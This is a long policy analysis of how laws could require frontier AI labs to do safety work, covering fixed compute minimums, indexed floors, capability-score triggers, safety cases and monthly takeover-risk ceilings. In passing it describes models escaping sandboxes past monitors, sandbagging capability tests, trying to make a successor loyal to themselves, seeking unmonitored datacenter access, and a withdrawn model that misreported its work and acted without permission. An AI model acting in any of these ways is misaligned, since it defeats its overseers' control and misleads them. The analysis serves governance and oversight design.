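There seems to be no published price for a full pre-deployment evaluation. METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't accept payment for the work. There is better information about how long evaluations take. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the biosecurity group SecureBio spent eight days on GPT-5.5.

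Benchmarks give a rough idea of the compute cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs AI agents through standard tests, spent about $40,000 on a single pass of nine models through nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. But agents' results vary between runs. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed on all eight runs. Running everything eight times would raise the total to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. These benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service, and tests on weapons or cyberattacks could cost much more. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the only overall estimate, a loose one of perhaps millions of dollars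 a year for thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities.

Suppose testing costs $5 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $1 billion a month in the first half of 2026 on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. If the large lab is about that size, a unit costs roughly $1 million, and $5 million spread over a year buys about 0.4 units a month. That is 0.04% of the large lab's research compute, 0.2% of the medium lab's and 2% of the small lab's, so all three could afford a minimum sized to pay for testing.

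The cost of testing is only partly fixed, because the same tests cost more to run on a more expensive model. The Hugging Face article lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10, a 150-fold difference. A small lab with a small model would therefore usually pay less. The cost also depends on the number of tests, and developers evaluate many versions of a model during training.

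Tests are also becoming harder to shorten. Researchers can cut the compute for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction is 2 to 3.5 times, because each item is a long task with its own random variation. Tests will lengthen as models take on longer tasks, so a minimum based on today's costs could soon be too small.

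### The burden on the three labs

At $1 million a unit, the 40-unit minimum comes to $480 million a year, almost a hundred times the $5 million cost of testing. Its supporters would have to defend most of that as funding for research and monitoring, where the fixed-cost argument is weaker.

If every lab's research compute doubles every six months, the minimum equals a fraction 40 / (R × 4^t) of a lab's research compute after t years, where R is its starting research compute.

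| Time since the rule took effect | Large lab | Medium lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 20% | 200% |
| Six months | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| One year | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Two years | 0.25% | 1.25% | 12.5% |

At the start the small lab can't comply, and after six months it can comply only by giving up all capability research. After a year the minimum still takes half of its research compute, but only a very small share of the large lab's. It takes about 20 months for the small lab's share to fall to 20%, which is where the medium lab started.

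Raising the minimum as the industry grows wouldn't solve this. To hold the medium lab at 20%, lawmakers would have to raise the minimum to 160 units after one year and 640 after two. A small lab growing at the same rate as the industry would then owe 200% of its research compute indefinitely. So a minimum large enough to matter to the biggest companies needs an exemption for the smallest, whether or not it rises.

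### Dollars, chip-hours or tokens

A fixed quantity needs a unit, and the choice of unit affects how quickly the rule weakens. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on research compute, and a rule requires a fixed $1 million, or 1% of that. The Hugging Face article assumes a price of $2.50 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, so the same requirement could be 400,000 H100-hours. At Claude Opus 4.1's price of $75 per million output tokens, it could be 13.3 billion tokens.

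Now suppose that after two years an H100-hour costs half as much and equally capable tokens cost a tenth as much. Both price changes are invented, but the direction is realistic. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, points out that the same level of capability quickly becomes cheap. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the lab's research budget grows that fast, it reaches $1.2 billion.

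| Unit in the rule | Fixed amount | Cost two years later | Share of the lab's research compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $1 million | $1 million | 0.08% |
| Chip-hours | 400,000 H100-hours | $500,000 | 0.04% |
| Tokens | 13.3 billion | $100,000 | 0.008% |

All three rules started at 1%. The dollar rule performs best. By the end, the required spending buys 800,000 H100-hours, twice as many as at the start. But a company with its own data centers sets the price it charges its own safety team, so it could meet a dollar minimum with fewer chips by charging more.

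Logs record chip-hours, but newer chips do more work per hour, so the rule has to specify a reference chip and how to convert hours on other chips into hours on that one. Tokens are the worst unit because a billion output tokens cost $75,000 with Opus 4.1 and $400 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate cost and compute thresholds for deciding which developers a law covers, so that each provides a check for errors or fraud in the other. Money is easy to trace when a company buys outside services, even if nobody knows how much compute the seller used. Compute is easier to measure when different chips cost different amounts to run. A minimum could likewise require a set amount of both money and compute.

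Neither would guarantee good tests. In one comparison in the Hugging Face article, an agent that cost $1,577 to run got 40% of a set of web tasks right, while another got 42% right for $171. A rule could instead list the required tests, as Illinois requires an audit. Falling prices would not weaken such a rule, but a regulator would have to keep the list current.

### Which companies to exempt

Existing laws and proposals exempt companies by size, although they mostly regulate disclosure and testing rather than amounts of compute. Illinois imposes its full duties, including the audit, only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

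Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold in June but added spending as an alternative to revenue. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses a lower spending threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a sample rule that isn't based on individual models.

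| Source | Training compute for a model | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois General Assembly | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates |
| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ operations | At least $100 million a year on training |
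| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No threshold | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

In the first three rows, a developer must pass both tests. Anthropic would adjust its revenue threshold for inflation, which makes little difference when training costs are more than tripling each year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's training compute is a poor guide to its abilities. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved sharply on earlier models by "thinking" for longer before it answered, and the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding while almost certainly falling below the 10²⁶ threshold. Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute wasted when a run fails and restarts. A company's annual spending changes more slowly and is easier for officials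 to follow. Some dangers also don't come from any one model, such as a company letting a foreign government steal a research secret.

A minimum could be set per model or per company per year. If it is set per model, a company could avoid paying again by calling its next model an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem for disclosure rules, since developers often build new models by modifying old ones. An annual amount per company avoids the dispute, but a company that releases ten models would owe no more than one that releases a single model. An annual amount therefore suits research better than testing, because the cost of testing depends on how many models need tests.

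### Staying below the threshold

Any size threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it, and a fixed minimum makes that reason unusually strong. If a company at the $1 billion research line spent all of that money on compute, it would have about 83 units a month, and the 40-unit minimum would take 48% of its research compute. In practice, some of the $1 billion pays salaries, so the share would be higher. To limit the share to 20%, even if all the spending went on compute, the exemption would have to cover every company spending less than $2.4 billion a year on research.

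Crossing the $1 billion line would cost a company $480 million a year, all at once. To avoid this, it could hold its spending just below the line or divide its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to deal with such splits. Banking regulators already use common-control tests to treat connected firms as one, and labor law has a similar test for businesses that operate as a single enterprise. So few companies work at the frontier that a sham split would probably be obvious. The Illinois law counts the revenue of affiliates under common control, and its definition of a person includes any group acting in concert.

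Creative accounting is harder to catch. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model, but Casper and his coauthors say that figure left out the cost of a stronger model that helped train it. A developer could also publicly release a half-trained model, then count only the cost of finishing it. Casper and his coauthors would count anything the same developer had recently released, for example in the previous six months. They would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. Without that exclusion, a company's safety spending could push it over the threshold.

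Phasing in the minimum would make the threshold less abrupt. A company might owe a quarter of any research compute above 83 units, reaching the full 40 units at 243. But the regulator would then have to measure research compute for every company in that range, and a minimum was attractive partly because it avoided that task.

### Small labs with dangerous models

The case for exempting small companies is partly about competition. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold protects startups, reduces pressure toward a concentrated market and lets regulators use their few experts where the danger is greatest. Anthropic made a similar argument for limiting requirements to established frontier developers, though it has a commercial interest in how such rules treat its smaller rivals. Rising training costs support these arguments up to a point, because few small companies will reach the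 frontier if a single run there costs more than $1 billion by 2027, as the trend suggests.

But a small company can be dangerous without reaching the frontier. The FAR.AI talk describes how quickly a new capability gets cheaper once someone has established it, so a small lab could match today's most dangerous models in a few years while spending far below any of these thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan find this more worrying than companies splitting up and admit they have no very good answer to it, though they think society should then invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Anthropic and ARI would have regulators review the thresholds regularly, and both expect that a threshold based on capability may eventually be needed.

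An exemption by size is a problem for the fixed-cost argument because it excuses the companies for which a testing minimum would make the most difference. If testing costs $5 million a year, a 20% floor already covers it at any company that spends at least $25 million a year on research compute. A company spending $6 million would owe $1.2 million of safety work, less than a quarter of the cost of testing. An absolute minimum would guarantee the money for testing, but it would nearly double that company's compute bill.

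One solution is to exempt companies whose models are weak, rather than companies that are small. Researchers already save compute on benchmarks by running tests that need little compute on every model and more demanding ones only on the strongest, as the Hugging Face article explains. A regulator could test for dangerous capabilities the same way, and a company whose model did poorly in the first round would have no further obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules triggered by dangerous abilities discourage developers from looking for them, so somebody other than the developer would have to run the first round.

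Larger companies could help pay for an absolute minimum. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund to keep evaluators independent of the developers they assess, and Illinois already divides the cost of administering its law among large developers. An industry fund could also cover tests at companies too small to afford them.

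## The case for a floor that rises with spending, revenue or capability

An absolute minimum starts to go out of date as soon as a legislature passes it. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Doubling every five months means growing more than fivefold in a year, so a minimum set for this year's models could be far too small for next year's. A percentage floor keeps up better because it grows with a company's compute, but it doesn't depend on what the company's models can do. A 20% floor requires the same share from a lab whose best model can do little more than write advertising copy as from one whose model can hack into a bank.

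An indexed floor, S ≥ f(X), writes the adjustment into the rule in advance. Its supporters argue that the duty to do safety work should grow with the danger, and that nobody can pick a number today that will still be right in a year. An index may also help people with different forecasts to agree. Someone who expects AI progress to stall can accept a heavy requirement for models far stronger than today's, since on that view it will never apply. (Whether the share ought to rise at all is a separate dispute, and in Gan's baseline the safety compute taken from customers comes early.)

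Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls rules like a rising floor conditional. They might bind one company and not another, or bind a company one week and not the next, so the choice of condition matters a great deal.

### Capability spending

A law requiring 25 cents of safety work for every dollar of capability research, or S ≥ 0.25C, is the same rule as a 20% floor, S / (S + C) ≥ 20%, and companies could get around it in the same ways. The wording can mislead, though. For the large lab, with 1,000 units of research compute a month, "25% of capability spending" means 200 units and "25% of research" means 250. A rule that made companies spend as much on safety as on capability research would be a 50% floor.

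The equivalence no longer holds if the rule uses last year's spending, as a law might because audited accounts arrive late. If capability spending triples every year, a quarter of last year's figure is only a twelfth of this year's, and the floor falls from 20% of research spending to 7.7%. If spending doubles every year, the floor falls to 11%. A rule based on old accounts would need a higher multiplier to offset the industry's growth.

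Accountants can check a spending index more easily than most, at least for totals, and companies are careful about what they tell a securities regulator. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to move into financial filings for the same reason. But accountants would still have to decide what counts. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi), reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including a team that designs its own chips and deals for $500 billion in compute. Neither is an experiment, but both let the company do more capability research later. The definition of a spending index has to specify whether they count, and in which year.

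Spending also measures effort, not success. A wasteful lab would owe more than an efficient rival with a more dangerous model.

### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest index to verify because auditors, tax authorities and investors already check it, but it is a poor guide to danger. Under a rule requiring safety work worth 1% of revenue, a conglomerate that earns 99% of its income from shops and advertising and does a little AI research could have to do more safety work than a lab with few customers and very large training runs.

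| | Conglomerate | Research lab |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $200 billion | $500 million |
| Annual research compute | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| Safety work required | $2 billion | $5 million |
| Required work as a share of research compute | 167% | 0.04% |

The conglomerate owes more than its whole research budget, and the lab owes almost nothing. If only AI revenue counted, the conglomerate would owe $20 million, or 1.7% of its research compute, which is still 40 times the lab's share. It would also have to decide how much of its income comes from AI. If it adds a chatbot to a shopping subscription without raising the price, it can claim that the chatbot earns nothing.

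A floor based on revenue also wouldn't rise if a company used its strongest model only for its own research, even though it would rise with each customer if the company sold access. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy.

Revenue makes more sense for deciding which companies a law covers. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

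### Total compute

An index of total compute counts all of a company's chips, including those that serve customers. It tracks how much research the company could do if it chose to, and an auditor can calculate the requirement without separating capability research from customer service. But companies with the same number of chips can use them very differently. Suppose two companies each have 2,000 units of compute a month and must use 10% of the total, or 200 units, for safety work. A company that uses 1,800 units for customers and 200 for research would have to give up all of its research compute or turn customers away, while one that uses 400 for customers and 1,600 for research would give up an eighth of its research compute.

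An auditor would have to find all the chips. Lifland thinks nearly every pacing proposal requires an inventory of compute, because the obvious way to cheat is to do forbidden work on chips the auditor can't see. Dean and Larsen would also make companies publish the ratios they use to convert different chips into one unit. Their example company has 7% of its compute idle, in spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. If the rule leaves out idle chips, a company with 2,000 units and the same idle share could cut its requirement by 14 units, and would have a reason to classify more of its chips as spares.

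Rented chips need a separate rule. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* set out a method of compute accounting that starts from a model's output and traces back all the computations that could have changed it. This method would count work done on rented chips, but companies would have to share records with each other.

### Measured capability

A capability score comes closest to what supporters of indexing care about. Two labs with the same budget and chips can have models of very different strength, and only a test would show the difference. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting its compute minimums using a single metric like Epoch AI's ECI, perhaps weighted toward risky abilities such as automating AI research, with some private benchmarks that companies can't train for. Lifland calls this kind of arrangement quasi-conditional because officials would respond to what they saw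 without committing to a formula beforehand, whereas a true indexed floor has a published formula.

### A quarter of compute by 205 points

ptd's forum post, with its 25% of compute by 205 ECI points and more after that, comes closer to doing so. If companies won't commit to this themselves, ptd wants governments to press them. The post concedes that the demand is mild. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at about 210 points, so safety would get its quarter only on the eve of that. Next to plans that often hold research compute under 20%, ptd writes, this "seems like a bad joke". The argument for it is that companies might accept it, and that a specific demand with a specific trigger could set a precedent for stricter rules.

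The 25% is the midpoint of ptd's range for nuclear safety costs, and the 205 comes from a comparison of disasters. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, did about $700 billion in damage. For the most damaging AI attack so far, ptd takes the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model then was GPT-6 Astra, at 169 points. The post then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. If D is the damage from the AI attack in billions of dollars, AI becomes as dangerous as Chernobyl at this score:

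169 + 5 × log₂(700 / D)

With D at 6 the answer is 203, and with D at 3 it is 208.

The Block's *Binance* supports the damage figure. It puts the theft at about $6.34 billion and reports that industry partners froze roughly half of it, which matches both ends of ptd's range. The exact figure hardly matters, though, because halving D moves the trigger by only 5 points.

The choice of attack is more doubtful. Forbes BiH's *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026) describes North Korean hackers who got into a company through a fake job interview and infected software, then spent months working through its systems. They used an internal AI tool at Binance to reach other engineers and collect credentials. AI was one tool among several, so the theft is weak evidence of what a model at 169 points can do by itself. Theft also transfers wealth, whereas much of Chernobyl's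 cost came from destroying it.

The weakest assumption is that danger doubles with every 5-point rise in the ECI. It rests on an old relationship between the ECI and METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. The horizon used to double with each 5-point rise, and ptd assumes that danger doubles with it. The post itself describes this as heavily simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every 3 points, the same method would put the trigger at 190 to 193. At 8 points per doubling, the trigger would be 224 to 232, well past the level at which AI outperforms the top experts. So 205 is a reasonable starting point, but the method can't show that it is better than 190.

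A law based on the proposal would also have to specify whose score counts. If the share rises for everyone once the leading company reaches 205, a lab with weak models would owe 25% because of a rival's score. If each company's share depends on its own score, only the leader would have to spend more at first. That fits the danger better but gives the leader a strong reason to dispute its score.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

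In an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build the tools to pace automated AI development. In response, IFP proposes that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them through careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and talent out of that research. The company could use them instead to serve customers, develop new applications, make models safer, or make society more resilient, for example by strengthening defenses against cyberattacks.

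The trigger is an activity, so the rule wouldn't apply to a company that used a very strong model only to serve customers. The plan also isn't quite a safety floor, because a lab can meet its aim without adding any safety work. Suppose the large lab does 200 units of safety work and 800 of capability research, and 300 of the 800 cross the threshold. It could meet the plan's aim by moving those 300 units to serving customers. Safety's share of research would rise from 20% to about 29%, but only because total research had shrunk.

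IFP doesn't want to slow AI progress in general. It thinks paced automated research could still improve models much faster than today, as long as jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos didn't arrive every day. It argues that people disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how much automation will speed up research, so a concrete threshold might let both camps accept the same rule. But Fist and colleagues, who set out the same plan, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

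Choosing what to measure is the hard part. IFP leaves open whether the rule should cover research above a certain speed or research into particular capabilities. A regulator could count the share of research tasks that AI leads. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks, but that is the company's own figure. The speed of progress is also hard to measure. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks show a new, faster trend beginning with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. A threshold based on acceleration would therefore have been crossed on Anthropic's benchmarks but not on Epoch AI's. IFP would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, write guidelines, with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

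### Capability scores as legal triggers

Such disagreements would matter more in court than on a research group's website. When the people who run an index such as the ECI add a benchmark or correct an old result, scores can change for models that haven't changed. A half-point revision would normally interest only specialists, but for a model at 204.8 it would decide whether the company had to give a quarter of its compute to safety. A law could prevent this by freezing one version of the index.

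However, a frozen index barely registers further progress once models answer nearly everything on its benchmarks correctly. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and a human collaborator have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which makes math tests with known answers look especially fragile. A regulator therefore has to either accept a changing scale or keep one that eventually stops measuring progress. It is probably better to change the index on fixed dates and score models on both the old and new versions, so that the threshold can be converted.

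Another possible measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its base models over time and, according to thezvi in *AI #197*, proposed them as a way to understand progress and help pace it. Unlike a benchmark, perplexity has no fixed set of questions that a model could eventually answer perfectly. But a base model is only the first stage of a product, and later training can add a great deal of ability without improving its perplexity at all. Companies would also have to use the same hidden text and count it the same way, because models split text into tokens differently.

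A single score averages abilities that can move in opposite directions. The same post judges GPT 6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, to be more intelligent than its predecessors but worse at many useful tasks. An index based mostly on everyday work might show little change in such a model while its hacking ability grew. That is a good reason to weight the index toward dangerous abilities, as the AI Futures Project suggests, though companies could then lobby over the weights.

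Unreleased models are harder still, because outsiders can't test them without the company's cooperation. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months with access to selected unreleased models and to checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The arrangement shows that outsiders can examine models before release, but a legal trigger needs more. The "selected" models may not include the strongest one, and the assessors are looking for models that work against their developers rather than producing a score. A rule would have to give the scorer access to every large model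 and specify when in training to test it.

A company could also hold its score down on purpose by making its models do worse on the tests than they can. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train a model further on the relevant tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and use AI to search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. These checks require deep access to the company. A company could get a similar result without deception by not working very hard to get the best out of its model during testing.

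Even an accurate capability score may not settle how dangerous a model is. Anthropic based its own safety policy on capability thresholds for years. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) lists among the policy's disappointments its failure to create a consensus about how much risk various models posed, especially in biology. A law can avoid that argument by attaching duties to the score itself, but it then depends on the score being a fair measure of the danger.

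### Cliffs and smooth schedules

If a rule requires 5% of research compute below 205 points and 25% from there on, the large lab's requirement jumps from 50 units a month to 250 when its score passes the line. Its capability research falls from 950 units to 750. A smooth schedule could start at 5% for a model at 169 and rise in a straight line to 25% at 205, then continue at the same slope:

required share = 5% + 20% × (score − 169) / 36

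| ECI score | Units required, cliff at 205 | Units required, smooth schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | 50 | 50 |
| 187 | 50 | 150 |
| 204 | 50 | 244 |
| 205 | 250 | 250 |
| 214 | 250 | 300 |

The smooth schedule makes errors in the score matter much less. If the score could be wrong by 2 points either way, the large lab's requirement would be uncertain by about 11 units, whereas a company scoring 204 under the cliff schedule might owe either 50 or 250. The smooth schedule also gives a company no special reason to stop at 204. A company waiting just below a cliff could keep improving its methods and then release a much stronger model all at once. Lifland warns of a similar buildup when a rule delays training runs but lets research on better algorithms continue.

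Anthropic's experience is some evidence against cliffs, where a large requirement takes effect all at once. Under its earlier policy, the company would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A smaller commitment would have been easier to keep. But Anthropic's rivals hadn't made the same promise, and a law would apply the same cliff to all of them, so the case is better evidence about voluntary pledges than about how sharply a legal floor should rise.

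Smooth schedules have drawbacks. Each new model changes a company's requirement, so the regulator has to score every one, and a company could lower its requirement by retiring its best model just before a test. Basing the requirement on the highest score the company has ever reached would prevent that. Some duties, such as letting an outside evaluator test unreleased models, also can't be phased in gradually and need a single threshold.

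## The case for requiring results

A company can meet any of these floors and still release a dangerous model. Safety work usually makes models safer, but one team might halve a risk with 10 units of compute while another uses 200 and learns little. The argument for an outcome requirement is that the law should demand what the public wants, AI that doesn't cause disasters, and let companies find the cheapest way to provide it.

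Suppose the large lab can keep a risk below some limit with either of two monitoring methods, one that uses 200 units of compute a month and one that uses 50. Under a 20% floor, it gains nothing by switching to the second method, because it would have to use the 150 units it saved on other safety work. Under a limit on the risk itself, it could use those units for customers or capability research. At roughly $1 million a unit, they are worth $150 million a month, which gives the lab a good reason to look for methods that use less compute.

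Some precautions wouldn't count toward a floor. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. If the large lab did this with its 800 units of capability research, it would make about as much progress as it otherwise would with 80, yet an auditor would still record 800 units of capability research and 200 of safety. Similarly, a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself should stop using that model until it has a fix. The company might lose weeks of work but use almost no safety compute.

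A risk limit also lets a company move quickly when it has good evidence that doing so is safe. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit because society would have more time with capable AI systems that can help with safety research. A risk limit also requires the most from the most dangerous companies, whereas a percentage floor is the same however dangerous a company is.

All of this assumes that a regulator can measure results well enough to enforce them, which is far from certain.

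### Results a rule could name

Outcome requirements differ in what the developer has to show.

- A capability threshold. The developer may not take a model past a set level of dangerous ability without safeguards to match. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs them before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too.
- Safeguard performance. Testers attack the safeguards, and the rule limits how often the attacks may succeed.
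- Misbehavior in tests. The rule limits how often a model deceives people or exceeds its permissions in a set of tests.
- Incidents. The rule counts real events, such as a model breaking into another company's computers.
- An accepted safety case. A reviewer must agree with the developer's argument that the system is safe enough.
- Estimated risk. Assessors put a number on the chance of a disaster, and the number must stay below a ceiling.

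A capability threshold has to be used with one of the other measures, because somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Incident counts are the hardest measure to dispute, but they are available only after harm has occurred.

In September 2026, OpenAI held itself to a standard on test misbehavior by cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The amount of safety work behind the model did not affect the decision. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results, and Altman described the cancellation as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. The case is weaker evidence of what the company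 would do with a model that was dangerous but very profitable.

### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from industries where accidents kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about whether to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, so a company would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train as well as to release. "Safe enough" there means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

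A developer that wants to start a training run might claim that the model won't damage any computer outside the company. It then has to support this with narrower claims, such as that the model can't get out of its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and that a monitor would stop any model that did. Each claim needs evidence, such as results from deliberate attempts to break the sandbox. Suppose the evidence suggests that the sandbox fails in one run out of 100 and the monitor misses one escape in 20. If these failures are unrelated, the model escapes unnoticed in one run out of 2,000, but if the same bug can disable both safeguards, the figure could be as high as one in 100. A good reviewer looks for connections like this, which are easy to miss in a checklist of safeguards.

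A safety case also moves the burden of proof to the developer, which can't proceed until it has persuaded the reviewer. Missing evidence therefore counts against the developer, whereas under a rule that relies on tests alone, a model passes unless the tests reveal a problem.

### A ceiling of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project admits that its preferred rule, a limit on estimated risk, would be hard to run. Under its proposal, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to a frontier company's systems as an employee. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover within a set period, such as the next month. The regulator would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare it with the limit.

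Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for the coming month at 0.5%, 1% and 2.5%, and the regulator gives the first assessor half the weight and the others a quarter each. The average is 1.125%, so the company is over a 1% ceiling. If the company then adds monitoring and the third assessor lowers their estimate to 1.9% as a result, the average falls to 0.975% and the company may continue.

The estimate covers a company's plans as well as its current models, because the company could train a much stronger model within the period. The group thinks companies might need contingency plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the company's datacenter. Assessors would also need reason to believe that managers would follow those plans. METR already publishes a risk report based on access that companies give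 it voluntarily, but the report contains no numerical estimates.

The 1% comes from a worked example. The group supposes that companies working at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. It supposes a 75% chance of takeover at that speed, which regulation could reduce to around 40% without letting China get ahead. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a separate risk r, the total risk is:

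1 − (1 − r)^54

If this total is 40%, r is 0.94%, close to the group's figure of roughly 1%. At exactly 1%, the total is 42%. (Adding up 54 risks of 1% would give 54%, which is too high because an irreversible takeover can happen only once.) By the same formula, the risk at full speed is about 2.5% per company-month, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by about 60% to meet the ceiling.

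However, the 18 months is the time at full speed, and the regulation is meant to slow companies down. If it added a year, about as long as the group thinks China would need to catch up with a halted American industry, the total would be much higher.

| Companies | Months | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly ceiling that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17% | 2.8% |
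| 3 | 18 | 42% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 18 | 60% | 0.57% |

A monthly ceiling therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless the regulator lowers it when the dangerous period gets longer or more companies reach the frontier. The group also expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the ceiling above the 1% average. If the ceiling were 1.5% and all three companies ran that much risk every month, the total over 18 months would be 56%. The formula treats the companies' risks as unrelated, and the total would be lower if the same flaw tended to cause failures at all of them together.

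The AI Futures Project calls the 1% threshold enormously high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A 1% risk spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month is nearly 14,000 times that rate, for an event far worse than a plane crash. The group chose the threshold by asking what American regulation could achieve alone while China kept developing AI. It would lower the threshold if China regulated its own companies and raise it if China sped up.

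The assessors would also need to agree on the event whose probability they were estimating. If they waited for a billion deaths to call something a takeover, governments might already have lost the power to intervene. The group prefers earlier signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own datacenter, but concedes these are still somewhat vague and harder to agree on.

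### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that Congress require developers of the most powerful models to test them for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI development. Quartz reports that an independent evaluator would review the findings, and the government could block or delay a release that posed catastrophic risks. According to The Decoder, Amodei offered the FAA as a model because aircraft must pass technical inspections before they fly. The power to block releases would make Anthropic's proposal an outcome requirement, since a duty to test only requires developers to do a certain amount of work, like the annual audit in Illinois.

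*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) extends the idea to work inside the company. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants companies to assess risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use one internally, as well as at release. Under his proposal, the authorities could stop a model's training or deployment if it reached a certain capability without matching safety and security standards. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

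Anthropic has applied some of this to itself. It delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by then. The start date depends on a result, but Anthropic alone decides whether that result has been achieved. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports safety experts' complaint that the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, a ban that no safety case could overcome.

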